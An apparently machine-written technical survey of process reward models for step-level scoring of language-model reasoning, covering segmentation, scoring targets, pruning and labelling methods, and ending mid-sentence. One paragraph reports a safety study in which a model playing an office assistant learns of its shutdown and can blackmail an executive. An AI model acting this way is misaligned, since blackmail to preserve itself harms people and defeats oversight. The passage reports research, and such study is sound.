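# Step-Level Reward Models for Scoring and Pruning Reasoning in Language Models

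## Step scores and the decisions they drive

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that scores written reasoning one step at a time. The reasoning usually comes from a large language model, which writes out intermediate steps as it works through a mathematics problem, a program or a task with software tools. The reward model reads the problem and the steps so far and returns a score for the newest step. Software can use that score to decide whether to continue a line of reasoning, abandon it, cut a useless step, or spend more computation where the reasoning looks unreliable.

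The method took its present form in 2022 and 2023 in work on school and competition mathematics, where a computer can easily check the final answer but not the argument behind it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) documents its spread since then to code, images, robotics and software agents.

### A solution cut into steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their labelling screen with a small algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator; what is the numerator? A language model might write:

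1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 14.
6. Therefore x = 14.

The model that writes these lines is the *generator* (many papers call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning). The whole text, ending in the answer, is a *trace*, and each numbered line is a *step*. A *prefix* is the problem plus all the steps written so far. The prefix after step 4 contains the problem and the first four lines of algebra, but not the later steps or the answer.

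A *rollout* is a continuation that the generator samples from a prefix through to an answer. Sampling is random, so rollouts from the same prefix can end differently. From step 4, one rollout may expand the bracket correctly and reach 14. Another may fail to multiply the 7 by 2, write 5x = 6x − 7, and get x = 7, which is wrong because the fraction would be 7/14, or one half. If 12 of 16 rollouts reach 14, the generator's chance of success from that prefix is about three quarters. Researchers call this chance the *value* of the prefix. A step's *advantage* is the change in value from adding that step.

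An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a finished trace. A *process reward model* (PRM) gives a score to each step, given the prefix before it. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, with p for the problem and τ for a trace of n steps, the two are

$$r = R(p, \tau) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i).$$

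For the trace that goes wrong at step 5, a good ORM returns a single low score, while a good PRM returns four high scores and then a low one, which locates the mistake. The PRM can also return that low score before the generator has written step 6, and every use of step scores during generation depends on having them this early.

### Where the step labels came from

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each sampled solution, producing 9,856 step labels over 1,560 solutions. At test time, the generator wrote 96 solutions per problem and a reward model helped pick one.

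Final-answer error rates were similar, at 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. The researchers also compared two generators, one trained on final answers alone and the other trained to imitate human-written solutions, and chose each one's answers by majority vote. Final-answer error rates were again similar (23.5% and 22.3%), but the quality of the reasoning behind correct answers differed more. Among correctly answered problems, 19.8% of the first generator's traces contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These two figures are noisy. The first ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to object to a step.

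ORMs and PRMs were also less distinct in practice than the formulas suggest. The ORM in this study predicted after every step whether the sample would end in the right answer. It was an outcome model because it learned from final-answer labels. Yet its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels, a surprise that Uesato and colleagues thought might be specific to the dataset.

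Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder competition problems with far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral (valid but making no progress), and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had to be mistaken somewhere in each. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end correctly, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

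When choosing among many sampled solutions, the PRM trained on these labels picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat the ORM, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The two models had learned from different solutions, which confounded the comparison, so the researchers also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels again did better. The researchers attribute the earlier near-tie to scale, because a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels and the advantage appears only as step labels accumulate.

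The leading laboratories do not publish whether or how their current systems use step scorers. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought, but this training could involve step scores or not. OpenAI also has not published the full technical details of o1 and o3, its first reasoning models. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from smaller open models.

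### Where a step ends

Reasoning must be divided into steps before the steps can be scored. *TRACES (2026)* reviews the common methods and concludes that there is no agreed definition of a reasoning step. The most widespread method is to split the text at a fixed delimiter, usually a blank line. This takes almost no computation, needs no second model, leaves the text unchanged, and always splits the same text in the same places.

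Splitting at line breaks also worked well in the original setting because Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned their generator to write one step per line. A generator without that training uses blank lines for layout, so splitting there can break a step apart. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" form one step and the equation they introduce forms the next. The first fragment makes no claim, so a score for it means little. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in code, multi-line algebra and lists of cases. Splitting only at blank lines can also merge separate steps when a model puts single line breaks between them.

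Longer traces need more rollouts to label. Xiong and colleagues found that most open models that reason at length before answering produce more than 150 steps per trace, separated by blank lines and averaging about 30 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their labelling method samples 16 rollouts after every step. At that rate, a 150-step trace needs 2,400 rollouts, compared with 96 for a six-step solution.

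One remedy is to have a language model divide the text into steps. For long traces, *Beyond the First Error (2025)* replaces all line breaks with spaces and then has a model divide the text again by meaning. Wang and colleagues warn that such a model may divide the text differently on each run and may alter it unnoticed. Xiong and colleagues guarded against alteration by keeping only the segmentations that reproduced the original solution exactly. They then fine-tuned the generator on these so that it marked its own steps as it wrote. For their smaller generator, the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0, and accuracy on a standard mathematics test barely changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after).

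Wang and colleagues use a rule that takes much less computation, cutting at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The stranded phrase in the example above ends in a colon, so this rule would keep it with its equation. Other researchers ignore the layout. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2026)* cuts by a token budget, and Liu and colleagues describe methods that merge neighbouring steps or cut according to the model's confidence. The choice is easier for agents that use tools, because the PRM scores a candidate action, such as a call to a program. *ToolPRMBench (2026)* tests PRMs in that setting.

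A builder should use the same rule for splitting reasoning into steps in training and in deployment. Liu and colleagues include a change in the format of the reasoning among the shifts that can degrade a reward model's performance, and a new splitting rule changes that format.

### Four uses, and what a wrong score costs in each

The least invasive use of step scores is *best-of-N* selection, which leaves generation unchanged. The generator writes N complete traces, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A PRM produces many scores per trace, so the builder has to combine them. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps' errors are independent. The common alternative is to take the lowest step score. The product penalises traces with more steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give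 0.36, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases. With the product, the rule for splitting traces into steps can therefore change which trace the system returns.

On recent school and competition exams, with 100 samples per problem, Lightman and colleagues got 72.9% of problems right by selecting with the PRM, 63.8% with the ORM and 61.3% by majority vote. In this kind of selection, a wrong score matters only if it changes which trace ranks first. The user then gets a bad answer, even though the pool may contain a good one. The good trace still exists, so a better scorer or a majority vote can recover it.

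The second use comes earlier, while the search is still running, and permanently drops partial solutions. Beam search, for example, extends several prefixes at once and keeps only the highest-scoring few. This *pruning* saves the computation needed to finish hopeless attempts, but it makes scoring errors much more serious. A *false prune* discards a prefix that could still have led to the right answer, and the search can't recover from it later because the continuation was never generated. Wrongly keeping a branch mostly just wastes computation, though a bad prefix may also displace a good one when the search keeps only a few.

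Small pruning error rates compound over many steps. Suppose only one surviving prefix can still lead to the right answer, and the scorer wrongly drops it with probability 1% at each step, independently. The prefix survives 10 steps 90% of the time, but it survives 150 steps, the number produced by splitting long reasoning at blank lines, only 22% of the time. The risk is lower in real searches because several prefixes are usually viable, but compounding is still a good reason not to prune at every line break. In early work, Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer error rose by 1–2% when they chose after each step instead of among full solutions, but they did not establish why.

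Pruning can also mean deleting steps from a single trace, which may already contain the answer, to save computation or make better training material. Correctness is the wrong measure here because a correct step can add nothing. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* instead credits a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above the level that all earlier steps had reached, so a repetition earns zero. This requires knowing the right answer, which limits the method to training. If a needed step scores too low, deleting it leaves a gap in the reasoning. Without step 2 of the algebra above, for example, the expression 3x − 7 appears without explanation. If a useless step scores too high, the trace stays longer than necessary. A deleted step can be restored if the original trace was kept, unless a generator has already continued from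 or trained on the damaged version.

The remaining use is *gating*, where the score determines whether to accept a step, sample alternatives or call a stronger model. In Xiong and colleagues' loop, the generator writes one step and a judge model accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the generator tries again from the same prefix, up to five times. In one configuration with their larger generator, the loop discarded about 295 tokens per problem and produced a solution of about 653 tokens.

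For a gate, a score's reliability matters as much as its value. A PRM may return 0.5 because its training data supports a prediction that half the rollouts will succeed, or because the step is unlike anything in that data. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability (2026)* therefore trains a PRM to predict both a score and its reliability, and uses the reliability to decide where to allocate extra computation in a best-of-N run.

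When a PRM gates a single trace, accepting a bad step does more harm than rejecting a good one, which is the reverse of pruning a search. After a wrong rejection, the prefix survives and the generator writes another step, or the system makes an unnecessary call to a stronger model. But an accepted error becomes part of the prefix, and every later step builds on it unless the generator corrects it. A builder who uses one PRM for both jobs should therefore set a lower score threshold for pruning than for gating.

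## Deciding what a step score should measure

A step score, usually a number between 0 and 1, can represent the probability that the step is correct, the probability that the generator will go on to reach the right answer, or how much the step changed that second probability. These targets often agree, but when they don't, even a perfectly accurate scorer can lead a builder to delete a useful step or continue a hopeless prefix. The builder therefore has to choose a target before labelling any data.

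### Correctness, value and advantage

Let s be the prefix before a step and a the step itself. Correctness depends only on what the generator has already written:

$$C(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is valid given } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "process reward model" (PRM) only for scorers that judge whether the current step is correct, and calls scorers that predict future success value models. Many other papers use "PRM" for both, so anyone who downloads a PRM has to check which target it was trained on.

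Value depends on what happens next:

$$V(s) = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid s),$$

where the generator writes the rest of the trace. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* adopts this target. A flawless step that follows a fatal mistake gets a low value, and a pointless remark near the end of a good solution gets a high one. Value also belongs to a particular generator, since a stronger model will usually succeed more often from the same text.

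Advantage isolates the contribution of the step:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad Q(s,a) = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid s, a).$$

Q is the value of the prefix with the new step added, so the advantages along a trace add up to the total change in value from start to finish. At each prefix, the advantages of the generator's possible next steps average to zero when weighted by how often it writes them. A positive advantage therefore means a step was better than this generator's average next step from that prefix.

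### An error and its repair

Suppose a generator has a 40% chance of solving a problem and writes a four-step trace in which it makes a mistake and then corrects it.

| Step | Value after the step | Correctness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.40 | | |
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Makes a sign error | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 3. Finds and repairs the error | 0.70 | 1 | +0.60 |
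| 4. Finishes the calculation | 0.95 | 1 | +0.25 |

A filter based on correctness keeps steps 1, 3 and 4 and drops step 2. It keeps the restatement, which adds nothing, and leaves step 3 repairing an error that is no longer there. A stricter convention scores the whole prefix and gives 1 only if every step so far is valid. The labels become 1, 0, 0, 0, so the repair gets no credit. Lightman and colleagues' labellers stopped at the first negative step, so they would never reach step 3.

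Value is a score for the prefix, so which prefixes are rejected depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the prefixes after steps 1 and 2 and accepts those after steps 3 and 4. The value after step 1 is below 0.5 only because the problem is hard. A threshold of 0.3 rejects only the prefix after step 2. In a search, either threshold would end this trace before the repair. Stopping after step 2 is usually the right decision, because nine in ten continuations from there fail. The average value over the generator's possible next steps is 0.10, so it can write a repair that raises the value to 0.70 at most one time in seven.

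Pruning by advantage would delete steps 1 and 2 and keep steps 3 and 4. Removing step 1 looks safe. Step 2 is harder to judge, because half of step 3's +0.60 only recovers the value lost at step 2. Deleting steps 2 and 3 together returns the value to 0.40 and loses their net gain of 0.30. Deleting step 2 alone produces a prefix whose value nobody has measured. Advantages describe steps in their original context, and each deletion changes the context of every later step.

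*GenPRM* (2025) combines two of the targets, on the view that a good step should be both correct and beneficial. It measures benefit by dividing the value after the step by the value before it. For the four steps above, the ratios are 1, 0.25, 7 and about 1.4. Requiring a ratio above 1 would mark the harmless restatement as bad, and *GenPRM* reports that this rule performed poorly. Ratios also exaggerate gains from a low base. A step that raises the value from 0.01 to 0.05 scores 5, far more than step 4, even though completions from that prefix still fail 95% of the time.

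### Counterfactual importance

Researchers who study how models reason often use a fourth measure, which compares a step with what the generator might have written in its place. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sample 100 rollouts with a sentence S in place and 100 more from just before it, where the generator writes some replacement T. They discard replacements that mean nearly the same as the original, judging similarity with a second model that turns sentences into vectors. Then they compare the final answers Y with the sentence and Y′ without it:

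$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(Y' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(Y)\,\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two answer distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If only two final answers are possible and replacement steps do as well as ordinary rollouts from the same prefix, the importances in the four-step trace are 0, 0.31, 0.79 and 0.32. The sign error and the successful final calculation score almost the same because the measure captures the size of a change but not its direction. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and add that shifts between irrelevant answers can inflate the score. Counterfactual importance can show an investigator which steps changed the likely answer, but a pruning rule must also account for whether each step made the correct answer more or less likely.

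Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt influenced the answer more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations.

In one of their traces, the model makes an error and then repairs it. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which suggests 20, but this overlooks the leading zero in the first digit, so the right answer is 19. The share of rollouts reaching 19 falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first. A correctness check would not flag sentence 13 as important, since it only starts a routine conversion.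 Forcing the model to answer immediately, a common shortcut in earlier work, also misses the sentence's role, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

The measure takes a lot of compute, and it becomes unreliable where the context almost determines the next sentence. If fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original, the estimate is based on only those few.

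### How often a step matters, and whether its text shows it

All these measures except correctness rely on rollouts, which are too slow to run at every step of a deployed system, so a trained scorer has to predict the result from the text. Du and colleagues tested how well a scorer can do this for advantage.

They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school exercises to the AIME competition. Three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote ten solutions per problem. They also ran the smallest model in its long-reasoning mode on three of the benchmarks. They split the traces at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts from every prefix.

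Their main analysis counts a rollout as a success if it reaches the same final answer as the original trace, whether or not that answer is right. They call the advantage computed this way *self-advantage*. It equals the ordinary advantage when the trace is correct, but when the trace is wrong, a high self-advantage marks a step that made the wrong answer more likely.

Fifty rollouts are a lot for PRM training but few for measuring a single step. When the value is near one half, comparing two neighbouring prefixes with 50 rollouts each reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per prefix. Du and colleagues avoided needing that many by using *changepoint detection*, which treats the value as flat over a stretch of steps and looks for where it jumps. A flat stretch of 25 steps pools 1,250 rollouts. They called a step *consequential*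 if the value jumped there by more than 0.1 with at least 95% probability and they could locate the jump at that exact step.

The labels replicated well. When the researchers identified consequential steps using half of the rollouts, 97–99% of those steps met the same criterion in the other half. Separate significance tests on each step replicated only 10–36% of the time. However, the method can attribute a gradual climb to a single step, and it never labels a one-step dip that reverses immediately. It could not separate steps 2 and 3 of the trace in the table, where the damage lasts for only one step.

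Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the smallest model's steps on held-out traces and about 0.5% with long reasoning switched on. This is partly because many problems are nearly settled at the start. With long reasoning on, 61% of the smallest model's traces had a better-than-even chance of reaching the right answer at every step, compared with 24% when it was off.

It is surprisingly hard to tell from a step's text how much the step changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model twice writes, in nearly the same wording, that it may have made an error. The first remark is about the problem setup, and the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, doesn't change. The second, about 85 steps later, is about the coordinates of one point. The model finds a sign error there, and the chance rises from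 about 0.52 to 0.94.

To measure this across the dataset, Du and colleagues had language models of up to 32 billion parameters rate each step's advantage. The models received the question, the correct answer and the entire trace, far more than a PRM has during generation. The researchers scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when consequential steps rank near the top. Random ranking gets about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1, because the labels are noisy. The researchers estimated a noise ceiling of about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict labels from the other half.

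The best prompted judge reached 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. Judges that instead estimated the value of each prefix, so that the advantage was the difference between two estimates, did no better than chance at any size.

Fine-tuning helped a good deal. Critics that learned to predict value from the rollout data scored 0.28–0.30 on traces with wrong answers, roughly half the ceiling, but only 0.065–0.10 on traces with correct answers. The gap was just as wide among the critics' most confident picks. Of the top 0.5% of steps, 55–60% were truly consequential in wrong traces, compared with 8–16% in correct ones.

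Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Obvious mistakes may be easier to recognise than the insight that makes a solution work. In wrong traces, the step that gives the final answer is also often an easy mistake to spot, because the models frequently produced a wrong answer at the end without building up to it.

Another result favours the second explanation. When the researchers measured advantage towards the *correct* answer, the gap, measured relative to chance, disappeared or reversed. Correct traces have the same labels under both measures, so the change comes from the wrong traces, where announcing a wrong answer no longer counts as progress. This version is more relevant to a builder, who wants right answers. It was also harder overall, with critics scoring between 0.028 and 0.092 against a ceiling of 0.60. Scores rose with the critic's size, whereas on self-advantage a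 1.7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as one with 27 billion.

Any scorer that sees only text has the same problem, because advantage depends on what the generator would have written otherwise, and the trace records only one of those possibilities. Such a scorer also can't see the model's internal activations. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps drives the final answer, and that a direction in those activations can control whether the model uses a step. The paper describes its measure as a probe that may miss some causal routes, so the measure can't establish which steps have no effect.

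Subtracting one predicted value from another also magnifies errors. Take a 100-step trace in which two steps each change the value by 0.31, the median jump that Du and colleagues found, and the rest change nothing. If a PRM's value predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the differences have errors of about 0.14. Flagging every apparent change of more than 0.31 would then catch one of the two real jumps on average, along with about three false ones. Errors at neighbouring prefixes are probably correlated, which would make the errors in the differences smaller. Even so, a PRM that can tell a promising prefix from a poor one can still be bad at identifying which step made the difference.

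It is unclear how far this carries over to stronger systems. The experiments used mathematics problems, small generators, and judges far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The prompted judges also improved with size.

### Checking, searching and deleting

A step score used to check work should measure whether the step is correct. A high value is weak evidence that the argument is valid, because a generator can reach the right answer from a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on different labels and tested how well each scorer located the first error in a solution. The test score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. A scorer trained on 264,000 examples with human correctness labels got 56.5, while one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by rollouts got 40.1.

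The ranking reversed when the scorers picked one of eight finished solutions. The rollout-trained scorer chose a correct one 65.9% of the time and the human-labelled scorer 64.9%. We would expect this if the two scorers had learned different targets, but they were also trained on different problems, the gap is only one percentage point, and a majority vote beat both at 66.2%.

Value is the natural target for search. If the generator will finish one prefix with a single ordinary rollout, the prefix with the highest value is by definition the best choice. The case for value is less clear when the search still has many steps to go. Xiong and colleagues contrast a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. A search that ranks by value picks the prefix at 55%, even though its latest step made success less likely.

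Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a search with limited room should give credit for progress too, because otherwise it fills up with continuations of whatever looked good early on. They rank steps by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where π is the generator, α is a weight, and the advantage comes from a different model μ, which they call the *prover*. One of their provers makes K attempts with the generator and succeeds if any attempt does, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K.

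With K = 4, the step that raised the generator's success rate from 10% to 50% raises the prover's from 34% to 94%, an advantage of +0.59. The step from 60% to 55% has an advantage of −0.02. The formula starts with the value of each prefix, which is the generator's success rate, and adds the advantage as a bonus for progress. With α = 1, the totals are 1.09 and 0.53, so the improving prefix ranks higher. With K = 32, the prover succeeds 97% of the time even from the 10% prefix, so the improving step's advantage shrinks to 0.03 and the 55% prefix ranks higher again. Good and bad steps get similar advantages when the prover nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter generator, Setlur and colleagues found that K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32.

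Advantage is the best starting point for deleting steps from a trace, because it is near zero for correct steps that change nothing. But it measures how much a step improved on what the generator would probably have written anyway. It doesn't measure *necessity*, which is whether the trace would fail if the step's content never appeared. Suppose a generator computes a needed intermediate result at a certain point 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time with the result and 10% without it. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the advantage of writing the result is only 0.08. This is below the 0.1 threshold, even though the solution would usually fail without the result.

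Du and colleagues derive the general relation. If π(a | s) is the probability that the generator writes this exact step next, the advantage over all *other* steps is

$$A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a) = \frac{A(s,a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

"LOO" stands for leave-one-out. In the example, 0.08 divided by 0.1 gives 0.80, the full difference between 90% and 10%. The more predictable a step is, the more its ordinary advantage understates the loss from replacing it. The researchers did not test this quantity, because the same step can be worded in many ways and it is hard to decide when two wordings count as the same step.

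A generator may also restate a removed step later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled a trace repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer returned, then measured the effect on the outcome. In their safety test, a model acting as an office assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. With a single resampling, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept only the rollouts where the content never returned, sentences that formed a plan were the most important, and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. The relative importance of sentence types may be different in algebra, but returning content is still a problem for any test that removes a step only once before measuring the effect.

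Low advantage is better evidence that a step can be deleted when a generator will continue from the shortened text, because the generator can often restore a missing result, though rewriting it uses some of the tokens the deletion saved. Nothing restores a result deleted from a finished trace kept as training material, so a builder should use low advantage only to select candidates for deletion, then measure the success rate with each candidate removed and its content kept from returning.

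## Labelling steps and training the scorer

The step labels used to train a scorer can come from people who mark steps as right or wrong, software that estimates value from rollouts, or a second language model acting as a judge. Some methods use no step labels and work backwards from final answers. Most experiments comparing these sources use ProcessBench, which tests how well a scorer finds the first error in a solution. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare human and rollout labels. Results are given as an F1 score from 0 to 100.

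### Human labels and exact labels

Human labels come closest to measuring correctness, but they aren't perfect. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports that annotators for PRM800K had to agree with reference labels more than 75% of the time to work on the final dataset, so up to a quarter of its labels could be wrong. That limit comes from the entry test, not from a measured error rate. The bigger obstacle is the cost of paying people to judge hundreds of thousands of steps.

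Steps can be labelled exactly when a program can check every move. Pisano and Navigli generated 14,714 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or pushing boxes around a grid, and translated each possible move into a sentence. A planner that always finds the shortest solution then graded the moves. The scores are 0 for an impossible move, 0.25 for one that makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 for one that forces backtracking, 0.75 for a valid but inefficient one and 1 for an optimal one. This produced about a million labelled steps on ordinary processors, without a language model.

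The puzzles don't read like natural reasoning, so the researchers mixed them with existing data. Adding them to PRM800K raised ProcessBench F1 from 60.6 to 62.9, and adding them to a noisier set of rollout labels raised it from 30.4 to 44.0. A strong scorer barely improved on mathematics (73.5 to 73.6) but rose from 32.8 to 35.9 on a test that also covers subjects such as medicine and physics. Exact labels from another domain seem to help most when the original labels are poor or the test lies outside mathematics.

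### Rollout labels

Math-Shepherd, a 2024 dataset of about 445,000 examples, replaced annotators with rollouts. Its creators sampled several after every step and compared their answers with the known one. Suppose K rollouts start from the prefix ending at step t, rollout k gives the answer $a_k$, and the right answer is $a^*$. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, write the two usual labels as

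$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The soft label estimates value, while the hard label is a proxy for correctness that assumes no rollout will reach the right answer from a fatally wrong step.

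This assumption fails when the generator can repair its own mistakes. Suppose a step is wrong but one continuation in ten fixes it. The chance that at least one of K rollouts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^K,$$

which is 57% for 8 rollouts. The rule "any success counts" therefore marks this wrong step correct more often than not. Extra rollouts make it worse, with 81% for 16 and 99.9% for 64.

Hard problems cause the opposite error. If a valid step leaves the generator with a 5% chance of finishing the problem, there is a 66% chance that all 8 rollouts fail and the step gets a label of 0. More rollouts do reduce this error. Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule but are imprecise with only 8 rollouts, which give a standard error of about 0.18 at a true value of 0.5.

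Using a stronger model for the rollouts doesn't reliably improve the labels either. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven rollout models with human labels from PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%, and a general model with 32 billion parameters (63%) did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion (66%). A stronger model can reach the correct answer from more of the bad steps, which inflates their labels, though the 32-billion and 1.5-billion models also differ in training. In *Beyond the First Error*, two models labelled the same 1,000 solutions and agreed on only 79% of the steps, with less agreement on longer solutions.

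The same paper reports that labelling nearly a million steps with 8 rollouts each took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or roughly 83 seconds of processor time per step.

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, Alibaba's model team, tested whether a stricter threshold would give better labels. Using 3 million examples with 8 rollouts per step, they raised the share of successful rollouts needed for a positive label from 1/8, where any success counts, to 7/8. Performance fell as the threshold rose. Stricter thresholds reject more repaired errors, but they also reject more valid steps on hard problems, which may explain the result.

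*GenPRM* adjusts for difficulty in two ways. It samples 128 rollouts per step on problems that the generator solves less than 10% of the time, 64 on most others and 32 on the easiest. It also labels a step as good if the value after the step is at least 80% of the value before it. A valid step that leaves the value at 0.05 passes, while a sign error that cuts the value from 0.40 to 0.10 fails. The scorer trained with this rule reached an F1 of 75.2, compared with 73.2 when a step was labelled good if any rollout from it succeeded.

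A builder who only needs to find the first error can avoid testing every prefix. According to *GenPRM*, the 2024 method OmegaPRM uses binary search. It first tests a prefix near the middle of the solution. If any rollout from there succeeds, the first fatal error must come later, and if all of them fail, it has already happened. Each test halves the remaining range, so a 150-step solution needs about 8 tests instead of 150. At 8 rollouts per test, that is 64 rollouts instead of 1,200.

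This saving depends on a trace never recovering once its rollouts start failing, and on each test giving the right result. If the middle prefix has a true value of 0.1, all 8 rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the search then looks for the error in the wrong half.

### Language models as judges

A judge model reads a step and returns a verdict, without rollouts. Zhang and colleagues also tested a judge in their January 2025 comparison of human and rollout labels. They labelled the same 860,000 examples once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter judge, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on each set. They also trained the base model on Math-Shepherd and on PRM800K.

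| Labels | Examples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Only the two middle rows are a controlled comparison, since the human labels cover different solutions. The pattern still fits the arithmetic above. Rollout labels did best on easy problems, where a generator usually finishes correctly after a valid step. They did badly on hard problems, partly because scorers trained on them rejected error-free solutions. On OlympiadBench, another part of the test, the Qwen rollout scorer accepted only 41% of error-free solutions, compared with 87% for the scorer trained on human labels and 97% for the one trained on judge labels.

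The 72-billion-parameter judge scored 61.2 when prompted to find errors directly, well above the 46.5 of the smaller scorer trained on its labels.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources through *consensus filtering*, keeping an example only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained. A scorer trained on this data clearly beat the one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter scorer, also trained on filtered data, reached 73.5, higher than the judge that had helped label its data.

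Filtering can't remove errors that both labellers make, and the disagreements it discards probably include many of the hardest steps. Hard and soft labels performed about equally on unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better after filtering cut the data from 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues point out that soft labels give many correct steps a target below 1, which blurs the line between right and wrong. This favours hard labels when the scorer is meant to judge correctness, but a scorer meant to estimate value for a search still needs soft labels.

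To improve the judge's labels, *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. It labelled 8 solutions to each of 8,000 problems this way, then trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer on about 63,000 of the resulting examples. The scorer's F1 was 67.5, compared with 63.9 when the judge had checked each solution once.

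The vote also beat a judge that could see the correct final answer (66.4). The researchers attribute this to the answer anchoring the judge, which then accepts flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and rejects sound ones when it doesn't. To check the labels, they annotated 788 steps by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The vote matched their annotations on 89% of steps, while a single check matched on 76%. With a judge no larger than the scorer, voting still raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1.

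### Learning from final answers and likelihoods

Checking a final answer takes almost no effort compared with labelling every step, so several methods train a step scorer on final answers alone. One family uses *implicit rewards*. A language model trains on whole solutions labelled right or wrong, while a reference copy stays fixed. The reward for step $s_t$ is the change in its log-probability:

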